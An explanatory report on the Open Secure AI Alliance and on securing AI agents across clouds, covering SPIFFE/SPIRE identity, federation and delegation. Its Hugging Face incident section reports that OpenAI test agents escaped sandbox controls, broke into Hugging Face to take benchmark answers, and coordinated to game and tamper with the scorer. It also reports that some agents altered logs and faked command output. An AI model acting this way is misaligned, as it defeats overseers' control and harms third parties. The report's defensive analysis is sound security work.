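# The Open Secure AI Alliance's tools for securing AI agents across clouds from several vendors

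## What the alliance is, what it announced and why

The Open Secure AI Alliance is a group of technology companies and foundations that build and share open tools for protecting software and AI agents. An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it use tools and act over many steps. The chip maker Nvidia launched the alliance with 36 partners on 27 July 2026. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts Linux and many other open source projects, has governed it since 2 September 2026.

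Members have offered code for proving which agent is calling a service, limiting what the agent may do, recording what it did, and finding flaws in the software around it. Several members sell competing clouds and security products. In its launch post, *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*, NVIDIA nevertheless set the goal of security systems that work across many vendors' products and have no single point of failure. How far the tools go towards that goal depends largely on what happens where one vendor's cloud connects to another's.

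### The parts of an agent

Suppose a retailer runs a purchasing agent in Microsoft's Azure cloud. Each night the agent reads stock records that a logistics company keeps in Amazon's cloud, works out which shelves will be empty by the weekend, and places orders through a service the logistics company runs there.

The model is the part that turns text into text. It takes in the stock records and produces a proposed order, but it cannot do anything else by itself, such as open a database or send a request. The harness, the software around the model, does those things by passing on the model's tool calls. It also gives the model context and coordinates its work. All this happens inside a runtime, the environment where the agent's code executes, which can limit the agent's access to files, networks and credentials. A guardrail is a check that filters or blocks an agent's inputs, outputs or actions.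 For instance, a guardrail might hold any order above $10,000 until a manager approves it.

Engineers call a running piece of software a workload, whether it is a container, a service or an agent process. The purchasing agent and the ordering service are both workloads, so in cloud terms the nightly job is one company's workload calling another company's.

A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training produces. A model has open weights when its developer publishes them, so anyone can run the model on their own machines. The retailer could then run the model in the same place as the agent. With a closed model, the harness has to send each request to the developer's servers, which adds a third company and whatever guardrails that company applies.

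The Linux Foundation, in *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026), argued that the harness determines how an agent behaves in practice, and reported that systems of several smaller models had often beaten larger frontier models because of how their builders connected them. If that is right, a security review that looks only at the model misses much of what determines the agent's behavior.

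### Why agents strain older security

Companies built many of their security systems for people, who type a password and confirm the sign-in on a phone. The purchasing agent has no phone, so the easy option is to give it a long-lived key, which works just as well for anyone who copies it.

The same machinery is usually designed for programs that do the same thing every night. An engineer can list the addresses that an ordinary stock-ordering script contacts and block the rest. But the agent chooses its next step while it runs, partly based on text it has just read, so someone may be able to steer it by planting a sentence in a stock record. Its permissions therefore have to allow actions that nobody wrote down in advance, without allowing everything.

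Assuming a single provider is also a problem, because Azure and Amazon's cloud each keep their own identities, permission rules and logs. An Azure credential won't work with the ordering service until somebody arranges for one side to verify what the other has issued, and when an order goes wrong, each company has only part of the record. The problem is older than agents. Campus Technology's *Tech Industry Leaders Launch Open Secure AI Alliance* reported that HPE, the server and cloud company, had already described it for ordinary services spread over data centres, several clouds and outside service providers. Agents probably make it worse because they make more calls between providers, and less predictable ones.

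### The Hugging Face incident

Nvidia's main example at the launch was a break-in at Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The break-in had ended two weeks earlier. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous system of AI agents had entered part of the company's production infrastructure, reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and moved between internal clusters over a weekend. The company found no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets. It did not yet know whose model the agents ran on.

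Five days later OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the models were its own. It had been testing them on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well a model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. To measure the most the models could do, it had reduced their usual refusals and left out the filters its products carry. The test environment gave the models no direct internet access, but they found a way out, inferred that Hugging Face might hold solutions to the test, and took some from its production database. According to OpenAI, the models were looking for answers to the test and nobody had ordered an attack.

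METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, then examined the agents' behaviour. Greenblatt (2026) summarised their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents, each in its own sandbox, had used an unsanctioned message board to help one another cheat, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. According to their recorded reasoning, the agents most often wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it or tamper with it, and less often wanted to find the solution to a specific task. This differs a little from OpenAI's first account. An internal research model drove most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model in the test, accounted for roughly 5%.

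The investigation's three members spent six days in total at OpenAI's offices, according to the opening statement that beSpacific (2026) reposted, and they took no payment from the company. Their agreement with OpenAI covered the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, but not the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards or the extent of the security compromise. Public information on those matters therefore comes mainly from what the two companies have written about themselves.

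Sources date the attack differently depending on what they count as part of it. Fortune (2026) put it at 9 to 13 July. In a technical report in August, OpenAI dated the start of the incident to 8 July, when agents in the test bypassed the internet controls, and said that parts of Hugging Face's production systems were compromised between 11 and 13 July. According to the same report, other OpenAI agents had already exploited a flaw to reach the internet by 26 May. OpenAI first noticed the activity behind the Hugging Face break-in on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the break-in, and connected the two the next day.

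The case was useful to Nvidia because of what happened during the clean-up. To find out what the intruders had done, Hugging Face's staff first tried frontier models sold through commercial APIs. They had to submit large volumes of real attack commands, and the providers' guardrails blocked the requests. Such guardrails rely mainly on the submitted text, which looks much the same whether it comes from an attacker or an investigator.

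The staff switched to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model with 744 billion parameters. Forkast reported that the Chinese company Zhipu AI had released it in June 2026 under the permissive MIT licence. They ran the model on Hugging Face's own infrastructure to analyse a log of more than 17,000 recorded actions (Fortune reported 17,600, most of which failed). It helped them rebuild the timeline, work out which credentials the intruders had touched and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face said this took hours, when such work would usually take days. Neither the attacker data nor the credentials it contained left the company's systems.

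The alliance's founders credit open models with somewhat more than Hugging Face does. NVIDIA wrote that Hugging Face had used GLM 5.2 to analyse the actions and "contain the intrusion", and the Linux Foundation wrote that the defenders could remediate the problem only because they had open models. In Hugging Face's own account, its existing monitoring system raised the alarm, and staff ended the intrusion by closing the original hole, rebuilding machines and revoking credentials. The documented use of GLM 5.2 was to explain what had happened. Hugging Face added that the episode was no argument against safety measures on hosted models, and advised defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready on their own machines before they need it. Closed providers can also offer a remedy, as OpenAI did afterwards when it admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access programme for security work.

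So the incident is good evidence that investigators need a model that will not refuse the job, and fair evidence that open weights are the most dependable way to have one. It also bears on the alliance's other tools. The test environment failed to isolate the agents, they picked up credentials exposed on the internet, and OpenAI detected the trouble eight days after the compromise of Hugging Face's production systems began. Some of the agents also tried to alter logs, and more than 7% of the transcripts that METR and Redwood examined contained faked command output, though Greenblatt described the fakes as easy-to-notice tests. Publishing model weights would not have changed any of this, but better isolation, short-lived credentials and logs that agents cannot reach might have.

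### From Nvidia's launch to the Linux Foundation

Nvidia also had a policy reason to act in July. SiliconANGLE's *Tech industry leaders join to form Open Secure AI Alliance* (2026) describes the launch in the context of a US Treasury threat to sanction Chinese developers of open-weight models. The week before the launch, Nvidia, Microsoft, IBM, Meta and more than a dozen other firms had signed an open letter urging policymakers not to ban open models outright. Nvidia repeated that request in its launch post and asked regulators to treat open models, harnesses and security tools as defensive assets.

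Several members named contributions when the alliance launched on 27 July. Nvidia offered models, data and NOOA, a research framework for building agents that are easier to test and trace. HPE cited its work on SPIFFE and SPIRE, which give workloads an identity. Hugging Face cited Safetensors, a safer file format for model weights, and IBM and Red Hat cited Lightwell, a source of signed patches. Microsoft contributed MDASH, which directs several AI agents to hunt for bugs, and SpaceXAI contributed the coding agent Grok Build. Nvidia described the alliance as building on Akrites, which the Linux Foundation (2026) announced on 25 June. Akrites is meant to give critical open source software a shared incident response team and a single process for disclosing vulnerabilities.

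Campus Technology noted that the alliance had published no integrated platform to join these pieces, no reference architecture (a worked design showing how the parts fit together) and no release schedule. The retailer with the purchasing agent would have found a list of separate projects and had to join them itself.

On 4 August, as the Black Hat security conference began in Las Vegas, NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency* listed further contributions under headings such as identity and permissions, harnesses, models, and resilience. They included Amazon's Cedar, a language for writing permission rules, and Uber's ADR, which reconstructs what an agent did and why. In *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026), published the same day, the Linux Foundation invited comments on a draft plan for SAFE, an exchange through which organisations would confidentially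 report AI incidents and near misses.

The announcements use "contribution" loosely. Cedar and the main components of ADR are open source code, but Okta was still developing its example implementations for agent identity, LangChain was still adding its recovery features, and Akamai contributed research and threat reports. Each tool therefore has to be checked separately to see whether it is usable.

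The Linux Foundation took over governance of the alliance on 2 September, Virtualization & Cloud Review reported in *NVIDIA-Founded Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (2026). The foundation had been a partner since the alliance launched, around five weeks earlier according to The Stack.

### How many members

The alliance launched with 37 members, including Nvidia. The best evidence is the Linux Foundation's launch-day post, which lists 37 names, including its own. Campus Technology reported the same total, "NVIDIA and 36 other" organisations.

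Other figures in the press differ mostly because writers counted the founding members differently. SiliconANGLE's launch-day report named twelve partners besides Nvidia "among almost two dozen more", which adds up to about 37. A week later, SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) gave the founding membership as roughly two dozen, perhaps because it left out the twelve named partners. Axios's *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) named two founders and "more than 25 other companies", a minimum that is consistent with 37.

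The higher counts probably include early joiners. Converge Digest reported more than 40 organisations. StorageReview, in *NVIDIA's Open Secure AI Alliance Launches With 35+ Members*, gave a figure close to the roster's, but nine of the names it listed, including Mistral, GitHub and Uber, are missing from the launch-day list. Companies were signing up within hours. Combs (2026), in *UAE's G42 joins Open Secure AI Alliance started by Nvidia*, reported the Abu Dhabi company's entry on 28 July.

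By 4 August the alliance reported more than 120 members. Nvidia later extended its launch page to match, and the page now lists 122 "inaugural partners". They include Amazon, although Nvidia wrote on 4 August that Amazon had joined that day. The page therefore does not show who was a member in July. It may also be incomplete for August, because it omits the investment company BlackRock, which SiliconANGLE counted as a member.

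Membership does not show that a company has supplied any code. Nvidia's two posts attribute specific contributions to 23 members, including Nvidia. The true number is likely higher, because the August post covered only a selection.

### The seven-layer stack

After the move, the alliance's website became the nearest thing to a common plan. The Open Secure AI Alliance, in *AI security has to be built in the open*, divides an agent system into seven layers:

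- Model and inference: the model reasons, generates text, predicts and explains.
- Agent and context: the agent plans, uses memory, selects tools and delegates.
- Guest harness: the harness orchestrates the work and requests an action.
- Policy, identity and governance: controls verify the state of things and apply rules, budgets and approvals.
- Enforcement: a control at the affected system allows, narrows or blocks the action.
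- Containment and recovery: operators isolate the agent, remove its access, stop it, roll back its changes and recover.
- Trusted foundation: the machinery underneath provides hardware identity, isolation, protected keys and evidence.

In the third layer, the harness requests an action, and controls that the model does not operate determine whether it is allowed. A planted instruction can still lead an agent to request the wrong action, but the request must pass a check that does not take the instruction as input.

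In Azure, the retailer's model proposes an order for 400 crates of bottled water, the agent picks the ordering tool and the harness makes the request. The policy layer then checks which agent sent the request and whether the order fits that agent's budget. Enforcement should happen at the affected system, the logistics company's service in Amazon's cloud, which might cut the order to 100 crates or refuse it. Containment requires both companies, because the retailer can stop its agent but only the logistics company can cancel an order it has already accepted.

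Some launch contributions have no obvious place in this scheme. Its seven layers describe an agent at work, while MDASH and Lightwell deal with flaws in software, largely before an agent runs it. The scheme also gives each function only one line. It includes no format for sending a policy decision from Azure to an enforcement point in Amazon's cloud, and no rule for whose policy applies when the two companies' policies conflict.

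## Workload identity: proving which agent is calling

Before the logistics company can cut or refuse an order, it has to know that the order came from the retailer's purchasing agent. A long-lived shared key is poor proof, because it works for anyone who has a copy. If a developer pastes the key into a public code repository in January, a stranger may still be using it to read stock records in June.

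*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) calls static keys an "antipattern" for agents. These keys are not cryptographically tied to the agent that should hold them, carry no identity, and tend to stay in use for a long time because they are awkward to replace. The paper is a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. Its six authors work for Amazon's cloud business, OpenAI, Okta and three other security companies.

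Storing the key in a secrets vault doesn't solve the problem, because the agent then needs another credential to open the vault. HPE's *SPIFFE/SPIRE graduates, enabling greater security solutions* (2022) calls this the "credential zero" problem. The solution is to identify the workload from facts about its machine and process that the cloud provider and operating system can confirm, so the workload needs no secret to start with.

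### SPIFFE, SPIRE and HPE's part in them

SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, is a standard for naming workloads and for the documents that prove those names. SPIRE, the SPIFFE Runtime Environment, is software that implements it. NVIDIA listed both at the launch as HPE's contribution. HPE (2026) claimed less that day, describing them as open source projects to which it "already contributes".

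Both are years older than the alliance. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), part of the Linux Foundation, accepted SPIRE in March 2018 and moved it to its highest maturity level in August 2022, according to CNCF's *SPIRE* page. The Linux Foundation therefore hosted SPIRE long before it took over the alliance.

HPE became involved in SPIFFE and SPIRE in February 2020, when it bought Scytale, a company started in 2017 by engineers from Amazon Web Services, Google, Okta and elsewhere. HPE (2020) described Scytale's team as the founding contributors to both projects. HPE engineers have since worked on both, and the company uses SPIRE in its own products, including the GreenLake cloud platform and the management software for Cray supercomputers, which can have tens of thousands of nodes.

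HPE looks like one important maintainer among several. CNCF (2022) quoted engineers from VMware and Uber who had taken part alongside HPE's, and HPE named IBM and ByteDance among the contributors. Maintainers review each change, and a technical steering committee sets direction and settles disputes, according to SPIFFE's *Get Involved* page. HPE's current share of the work is harder to determine. Debian's *CODEOWNERS* file for version 2.6.0 of go-spiffe, a library for programs that use SPIFFE, gives a small clue. It lists three people, one of whom appears to be Agustín Martínez Fayó, an HPE engineer in 2022.

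A company can install SPIRE today without waiting for the alliance. ByteDance reported in 2022 that it had used SPIFFE and SPIRE to secure hundreds of thousands of workloads, and the security firm Cure53 audited SPIRE and judged it "a secure project created with security in mind". Both the report and the audit came before companies ran AI agents in large numbers.

SPIFFE establishes which workload is calling, but somebody still has to write the rules on what each caller may do. NVIDIA and HPE therefore claim a little too much when they write that the projects ensure that only authorized workloads communicate and reach company resources.

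### From a running process to a signed document

SPIFFE gives each workload a name that looks like a web address, such as `spiffe://retailer.example/purchasing-agent`. The first part, `retailer.example`, names the trust domain, which is the set of workloads that get their identities from the same authority. The rest is a path, and SPIFFE's core specification lets the administrator decide what it means.

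SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* describes two programs that establish workload identity. The SPIRE Server holds the trust domain's signing keys and a register of workloads. A SPIRE Agent, which is not an AI agent, runs on each machine and handles the workloads there.

An administrator begins by adding a registration entry to the Server. For the purchasing agent it might look like this:

```
spire-server entry create \
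  -parentID <ID of the SPIRE Agent on the Azure machine> \
  -spiffeID spiffe://retailer.example/purchasing-agent \
  -selector unix:user:purchasing \
  -federatesWith spiffe://logistics.example
```

The parent is the SPIRE Agent on the machine where the purchasing agent may run. The selector is a property the process must have, here that it runs under the Linux account `purchasing`. If an entry lists several selectors, the process must match all of them, as Edera's *Workload identity with SPIFFE and SPIRE* notes. The last line matters only for calls to another trust domain.

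SPIRE first verifies the machine's identity, a step its developers call node attestation. In Amazon's cloud, the SPIRE Agent retrieves an instance identity document, which describes that particular virtual machine, from the platform and sends it to the SPIRE Server. The Server checks the document with Amazon. In Azure, a managed identity that Microsoft's cloud assigns to the machine serves the same purpose. A company with its own hardware can use a key inside a security chip or a join token that expires after one use.

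If the check succeeds, the Server gives the SPIRE Agent its own identity and sends it only the registration entries for that machine. The SPIRE Agent requests a signed document for each entry and keeps these documents ready.

Workload attestation comes next, when the purchasing agent starts. Its process connects to a local socket, the Workload API, and requests an identity without presenting a password. The SPIRE Agent queries the operating system's kernel to identify the calling process, then looks up that process's properties, such as its user account, file path or Kubernetes namespace. It compares these with the selectors and returns the matching identity document.

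How much this proves depends on the selector. With `unix:user:purchasing` alone, any program running under that account receives the purchasing agent's identity. An administrator can limit the identity to one build of the software by also requiring a particular container image.

SPIFFE calls the document an SVID, for SPIFFE Verifiable Identity Document. It comes in two established forms:

- An X.509-SVID is a certificate of the kind that websites use, with the SPIFFE ID written inside. A private key goes with it, and the workload has to use that key to prove that the certificate is its own.
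- A JWT-SVID is a short signed text, a JSON Web Token. It states the workload's SPIFFE ID, the audience (the service that should accept it) and an expiry time. No private key of the workload's goes with it.

SPIRE issues short-lived certificates and replaces each one before it expires. SPIFFE's tutorial *Deploying a Federated SPIRE Architecture* sets the lifetime to one hour, so a nightly job that runs for three hours would use at least three certificates without anyone renewing them by hand. If a thief copies a certificate and its private key at 2:10 and the certificate expires at 3:00, he can use them for fifty minutes, whereas a stolen shared key could work for months.

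### The purchasing agent calls the stock database

The retailer and the logistics company each have their own SPIRE Server and their own trust domain.

| | Retailer | Logistics company |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud | Azure | Amazon's cloud |
| Workload | Purchasing agent | Stock database service |
| SPIFFE ID | `spiffe://retailer.example/purchasing-agent` | `spiffe://logistics.example/stock-db` |
| Evidence about the machine | Azure managed identity | Amazon instance identity document |
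| Foreign keys it needs | Those of `logistics.example` | Those of `retailer.example` |

At first neither side can verify the other, because each has only its own authority's public keys. Federation solves this by having each company publish a trust bundle at a fixed web address. The bundle is a file with the public keys that verify documents from the company's trust domain. It contains no secrets, and SPIFFE's federation standard forbids the publisher from requiring a login to access it.

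An administrator at the retailer then configures the retailer's SPIRE Server with the logistics company's trust domain name, the web address of its bundle, and the method for authenticating that address. An administrator at the logistics company does the same for the retailer. If they choose ordinary web certificates, the two Servers can start fetching bundles immediately. If they choose SPIFFE certificates, the companies must first exchange copies of their bundles separately, because a Server cannot check a SPIFFE certificate from another domain without that domain's keys.

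An attacker who changes the web address in the retailer's configuration can supply false keys, and the purchasing agent will then accept a fake database as real. The standard therefore warns against sending these settings by ordinary email. It also notes that a company that stores its bundle with a hosting provider is trusting that provider to serve the right keys. If the retailer kept its bundle in Amazon's storage service, proving the retailer's identity would depend partly on Amazon, even though the agent runs in Azure.

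Because keys change, each Server regularly checks the other's address for new ones, every five minutes if the bundle doesn't specify an interval. The standard recommends publishing a new key three to five intervals before its first use. With a five-minute interval, that is 15 to 25 minutes, so a partner can miss one or two updates without losing its connection.

The call uses mutual TLS. TLS is the protocol that encrypts web traffic, and "mutual" means that both sides present a certificate, whereas normally only the website does. The database service checks the purchasing agent's certificate against the rules below. Most of them come from SPIFFE's *X509-SVID* specification, and the service's software may apply the rules in a different order.

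1. The certificate must contain exactly one name in web-address form. The name must begin with `spiffe://` and have a path after the trust domain. Here it is `spiffe://retailer.example/purchasing-agent`.
2. The name belongs to `retailer.example`, so the service picks the retailer's bundle and ignores every other bundle it holds.
3. A key in that bundle must have signed the certificate, either directly or through a chain of intermediate certificates, and the certificate must not have expired.
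4. The certificate must identify a workload. The service rejects a certificate that has the power to sign others.
5. The purchasing agent's side must sign part of the handshake with the private key that matches the certificate. Someone who has copied only the certificate fails here.
6. The service looks for `spiffe://retailer.example/purchasing-agent` among the callers it admits.

The purchasing agent's software checks the database's certificate the same way, against the `logistics.example` bundle. It should also require the exact name `spiffe://logistics.example/stock-db`. Otherwise any workload at the logistics company, including a compromised test server, could pose as the database.

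Picking the right bundle in the second check is easy to overlook. If the database service pooled all its partners' keys and accepted a certificate signed by any partner, a rival retailer that also trades with the logistics company could sign a certificate in the name of `spiffe://retailer.example/purchasing-agent` and gain access. The federation standard therefore forbids merging bundles from different trust domains. Envoy, a widely used open source proxy, keeps them apart by using the name in the certificate to choose the bundle, as its *SPIFFE Certificate Validator* documentation explains.

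The example assumes that the logistics company runs the database service itself and can make it accept SPIFFE certificates. Many services accept only their own vendor's credentials. In that case, Kasselman and colleagues propose that the agent exchange its SPIFFE document for a short-lived credential that the service accepts. This keeps long-lived keys out of the agent but adds an exchange point to configure and defend.

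### How the work grows

A federation relationship runs in one direction. If the logistics company subscribes to the retailer's bundle, it can verify the retailer's workloads, but the retailer can't verify the logistics company's. Mutual TLS between them requires each company to subscribe to the other's bundle.

If *n* trust domains all federate with one another, each must subscribe to the other *n* − 1, for a total of *n*(*n* − 1) subscriptions. Four trust domains need 12 subscriptions and ten need 90. A newcomer to a group of *n* adds 2*n*, because it must subscribe to every member and every member must subscribe to it. Software fetches the bundles, but people have to enter, protect and sometimes repair the settings. When a company moves its bundle to a new web address, it must get every partner to change a setting, which the federation standard calls "delicate and error-prone".

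The formula is an upper limit. If the retailer has three suppliers that never call one another, it needs six subscriptions, not twelve. More important, a trust domain is an administrative unit and need not match a cloud. SPIRE can attest machines in Azure, Amazon's cloud and Google's, so a company with workloads in all three could put them under a single trust domain and avoid internal federation. But anyone who steals that domain's signing key can forge identities in all three clouds. Splitting the domain limits the damage but makes the subscriptions necessary again.

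Trust domain names can also collide because no registry assigns them. If two companies both chose `production`, each company's system would still work on its own, but the two could not federate. The core specification advises operators to build the name from an internet domain they own.

Pairwise setup suits a retailer and its regular suppliers, but it is much less suitable for an agent that needs to use a service it has just discovered. The IETF's internet draft *WIMSE Trust Domain Discovery* (July 2026) describes how a service could look up the keys of a trust domain it has never dealt with, which would remove some of the manual work. The draft deliberately leaves open whether the new domain should be trusted. Deciding that probably takes longer than finding the keys, since it involves contracts and security reviews.

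### What a valid identity leaves out

The handshake proves that the process at the other end is one the retailer registered as `purchasing-agent`. It does not prove which employee started the job, what the job is, or what the agent intends to do next. Some vendors promise more, including HashiCorp, which sells security software and wrote that a SPIFFE ID can prove an agent's "origin, capabilities, and trust level". That is fair for origin, but capabilities and trust level could only be labels that the retailer's administrator had typed into the ID's path, and SPIFFE does not test whether they are true.

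An SVID can carry extra statements, such as a claim that a certain manager approved tonight's order. The core specification urges caution about believing these statements across trust domains. The logistics company did not see the manager sign in, so an attacker who has compromised the retailer's systems can attach any manager's name to any request.

**One name can also cover many agents.** SPIRE identifies processes, so if the retailer runs a purchasing agent, a returns agent and a pricing agent inside one Python process, all three receive the same identity. The database's log then shows `purchasing-agent` whichever of them made the query. Agents in separate processes can also share an identity, because an administrator can register one ID for a whole group of machines. If OpenAI's 1,200 test agents had all shared one registration entry, a server they contacted would have recorded a single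 name.

The remedy is to run each agent in its own process or container, with selectors that tell it apart from the others. This takes more memory and administrative work, and it becomes tedious when an agent starts dozens of short-lived helpers.

A manipulated agent is harder to stop. If a planted sentence in a stock record leads the agent to ask the database for the logistics company's customer list, all six checks still succeed, because the agent's certificate is genuine and current, the right authority signed it, and the agent's side holds the private key. Only a rule about what `purchasing-agent` may read can stop the query.

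Kasselman and colleagues partly address this by forbidding any access to credentials for the model, so that a planted instruction cannot make it print them. Bu (2026), in *Review of draft-klrc-aiagent-auth (editor's copy)*, suggested also separating the component that uses the credentials from the planner that reads untrusted text. If that text misled the planner, the component with the credentials would still apply its own narrower rules.

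This separation is easy to get wrong in SPIRE because the Workload API requires no password and identifies callers by their properties. If the harness lets the model run shell commands under the `purchasing` account, those commands match the same selector as the agent and can request its certificate and private key. The operator therefore has to run the model's commands under a different account or block their access to the API's socket. Edera's container software, for example, gives a workload access to the socket only when the operator requests it.

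### Stolen tokens and compromised machines

Mutual TLS works well when the agent connects directly to the service. Large companies often put a load balancer or gateway in between, and the encrypted connection may end there. If it does, the service receives the gateway's certificate instead of the agent's. A JWT-SVID avoids this problem because it travels with the request.

Anyone who copies a JWT-SVID can use it until it expires. SPIFFE's *JWT-SVID* specification states that its rules reduce this risk but don't remove it. The audience field helps by naming the token's intended recipient, so the ordering service should refuse a token meant for the database. A token with two audiences loses that protection. If the purchasing agent sends the database a token that also names the ordering service, anyone who controls the database can forward the token and place orders as the purchasing agent.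 The specification strongly recommends one audience per token.

SPIFFE's newer *WIT-SVID* token format closes most of the gap. The token contains the workload's public key, and the recipient must reject it unless the sender also proves possession of the private key, so someone who steals only the token cannot use it. The level of protection depends on what the proof covers. If the sender signs a proof for "read stock records for store 12", a thief who intercepts both the token and the proof can at most repeat that request. If the proof names only the recipient, the thief can send that recipient other requests until the proof expires. SPIFFE still classes the format as "incubating" and expects few programming languages to support it at first.

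The same specification recommends that JWT-SVIDs last from a few seconds to a few minutes, compared with minutes to hours for the two forms that need a private key. Short lifetimes matter because SPIFFE has no way to revoke an individual WIT-SVID. Likewise, deleting the purchasing agent's registration entry stops new certificates from being issued, but the current one remains valid until it expires. If that certificate lasts an hour, the agent can send many queries before then. The logistics company can act faster by removing the agent from its list of allowed callers.

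A compromised machine is worse than a stolen token. The SPIRE Agent gets its information about processes from the kernel, so an attacker who controls the kernel can make any program look like the purchasing agent. The attacker may not need to do this, because the SPIRE Agent creates private keys for the workloads on its machine and keeps their certificates in memory, where the attacker could copy them. The SPIRE Agent also replaces certificates as they expire, which gives the attacker new ones.

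The damage is limited because the Server gives each SPIRE Agent only the entries for its own machine, so the attacker gets the identities registered there, not those of the whole trust domain. If an administrator registers the purchasing agent for fifty machines so that it can run on any of them, an attacker can get its identity by compromising any one of the fifty. Keeping keys in secure hardware makes them harder to copy, and evidence about the machine's state could help the Server detect tampering.

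If the attacker gains access to the SPIRE Server and its signing keys, he can create any identity in `retailer.example`, and every partner that federates with the retailer will accept it. The logistics company can respond by deleting the retailer's bundle and no longer fetching new copies. Once all the logistics company's services have dropped the old keys, this shuts out both the attacker and every legitimate workload the retailer has.

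### Standards work on agent identity

In the most developed proposal so far, Kasselman and colleagues argue that, despite these limits, agents mostly don't need an identity system of their own. They treat an agent as another kind of workload and invent no new protocol. Each agent gets exactly one identifier, which may be a SPIFFE ID, and short-lived credentials that the platform renews automatically. They describe mutual TLS for direct connections. Where gateways interrupt the connection, the agent signs each request or sends a key-bound token with it.

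IDPro's *Assembly Required*, which recounts how the draft came about, attributes the problem to an "assembly gap" rather than missing standards. It argues that new proposals for agent identity kept reinventing token formats and even the idea of workload identity, although large companies had been running working versions for years.

This seems right for the narrow question of who is calling. None of the six checks depends on whether the caller is a fixed script or a language model, and a new protocol would lack the years of testing that TLS has had. The rule of one identifier per agent is the weak point. It assumes that an operator can say where one agent ends and the next begins, and SPIRE can apply it only if the operator also runs separate agents in separate processes.

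The draft is not yet a standard, but the IETF's working group on workload identity, WIMSE, has adopted it. By 9 September 2026, a version under the group's name had replaced the one Kasselman and colleagues published in July.

The IETF draft *OAuth SPIFFE Client Authentication* (March 2026) lets a workload use its SVID instead of a stored password to authenticate to an OAuth server, which issues access tokens. A JWT-SVID must name that server as its only audience, which blocks the forwarding trick described above.

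Red Hat, another member of the alliance, has tried combining such pieces for AI agents. Its *Wiring zero trust identity for AI agents* (2026) presents a design in which SPIFFE certificates identify the services to one another. A separate token carries the user's authority, and a component called AuthBridge exchanges that token along the way. Red Hat published the design on its emerging technologies blog and does not offer it as a supported product.

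## Permissions: deciding what an identified agent may do

Suppose Ana, a buyer at the retailer, asks the purchasing agent to order 400 crates of bottled water. The SPIFFE certificate authenticates the agent by showing who is calling. Authorization determines what that caller may do, such as place orders up to $10,000. Delegation concerns the person the agent is acting for. If the logistics company knows that this person is Ana, it can also check whether she may order for the store.

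The crude way to let an agent act for someone is to give it that person's session or password. If Ana does this, the logistics company can't tell the agent from her, and the agent can do everything she can, including changing the delivery address. Red Hat's *When an AI agent acts on your behalf* (2026) contrasts this impersonation with delegation, in which the agent keeps its own identity and receives a limited grant. Red Hat's demonstration uses "permission intersection", which allows an action only if both the person and the agent have permission for it. If Ana may order up to $50,000 and the agent up to $10,000, the limit is $10,000. If a trainee with no ordering rights uses the same agent, it can't order anything.

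### Cross App Access

Okta, which sells sign-in systems to companies, led the design of Cross App Access (XAA), a protocol for delegation between applications. *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026) specifies it as an extension of OAuth, the protocol behind prompts to let one app read your calendar in another. In ordinary OAuth, the two apps connect directly, and the connection isn't visible to the company's identity provider, the service where its staff sign in. XAA routes the access request through the identity provider.

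Four parties take part:

| Role in the protocol | In the example |
|---|---|
| Client | The retailer's purchasing agent application |
| Identity provider | The retailer's Okta account |
| Resource authorization server | The logistics company's token service |
| Resource server | The logistics company's ordering service |

An order then goes through these steps:

1. Ana signs in through Okta, and the agent application receives an ID token, a signed statement that she has done so.
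2. The application sends this token to Okta, proves its own identity, and requests access to the ordering service on Ana's behalf. If Okta agrees, it returns an Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant, or ID-JAG.
3. The application presents the ID-JAG to the logistics company's token service, which checks it and issues an access token.
4. The application calls the ordering service with the access token.

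The new element, the ID-JAG, names Okta as the issuer, Ana as the person, the logistics company's token service as the only recipient, and the agent application as the client that may use it. It also includes an expiry time and usually a list of scopes, which are named permissions such as `orders.create`. The token service must reject the ID-JAG if a different client presents it.

In step 2, Okta applies rules the retailer's administrators wrote to determine whether this application may act for Ana at this service, and with which scopes. It can grant less than the application requested, or require Ana to sign in again with a stronger method. The logistics company still makes its own decision in step 3, and can narrow the grant further or refuse it.

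Scopes are coarse, because `orders.create` covers an order for one crate as well as one for ten thousand. The draft also lets the parties exchange structured details, which could name a product and a quantity, but both companies would have to agree on what the fields mean. Okta (2026) made Agent SSO, which is built on XAA, generally available on 24 August and included it in its core sign-in plans. Agent SSO has the same limit, since it governs only which applications an agent can reach. Finer controls come with Okta for AI Agents, a separate subscription. In a table comparing the two products, Okta put "N/A" for Agent SSO under "What can they do?"

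XAA also works only if the logistics company already accepts the retailer's identity provider when the retailer's staff sign in to its systems. A regular supplier with a customer portal may well do so, but a service that the agent has just found won't.

The nightly job fits less well, since nobody is signed in at 2 a.m. The draft allows, but doesn't require, an identity provider to accept a refresh token, a longer-lived credential from an earlier sign-in. Even if Okta accepts one, the order would go out in Ana's name while she is asleep. It is probably more honest for an unattended agent to act under its own workload identity, with permissions the two companies have agreed on.

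### How quickly a withdrawn permission takes effect

In the draft's examples, the ID-JAG lasts five minutes and the access token lasts 24 hours. If the retailer withdraws the agent's permission at 10:00, Okta can refuse the next request. But an access token that the logistics company issued at 9:59 could still work until the next morning, unless the company cancels it or had chosen a shorter lifetime.

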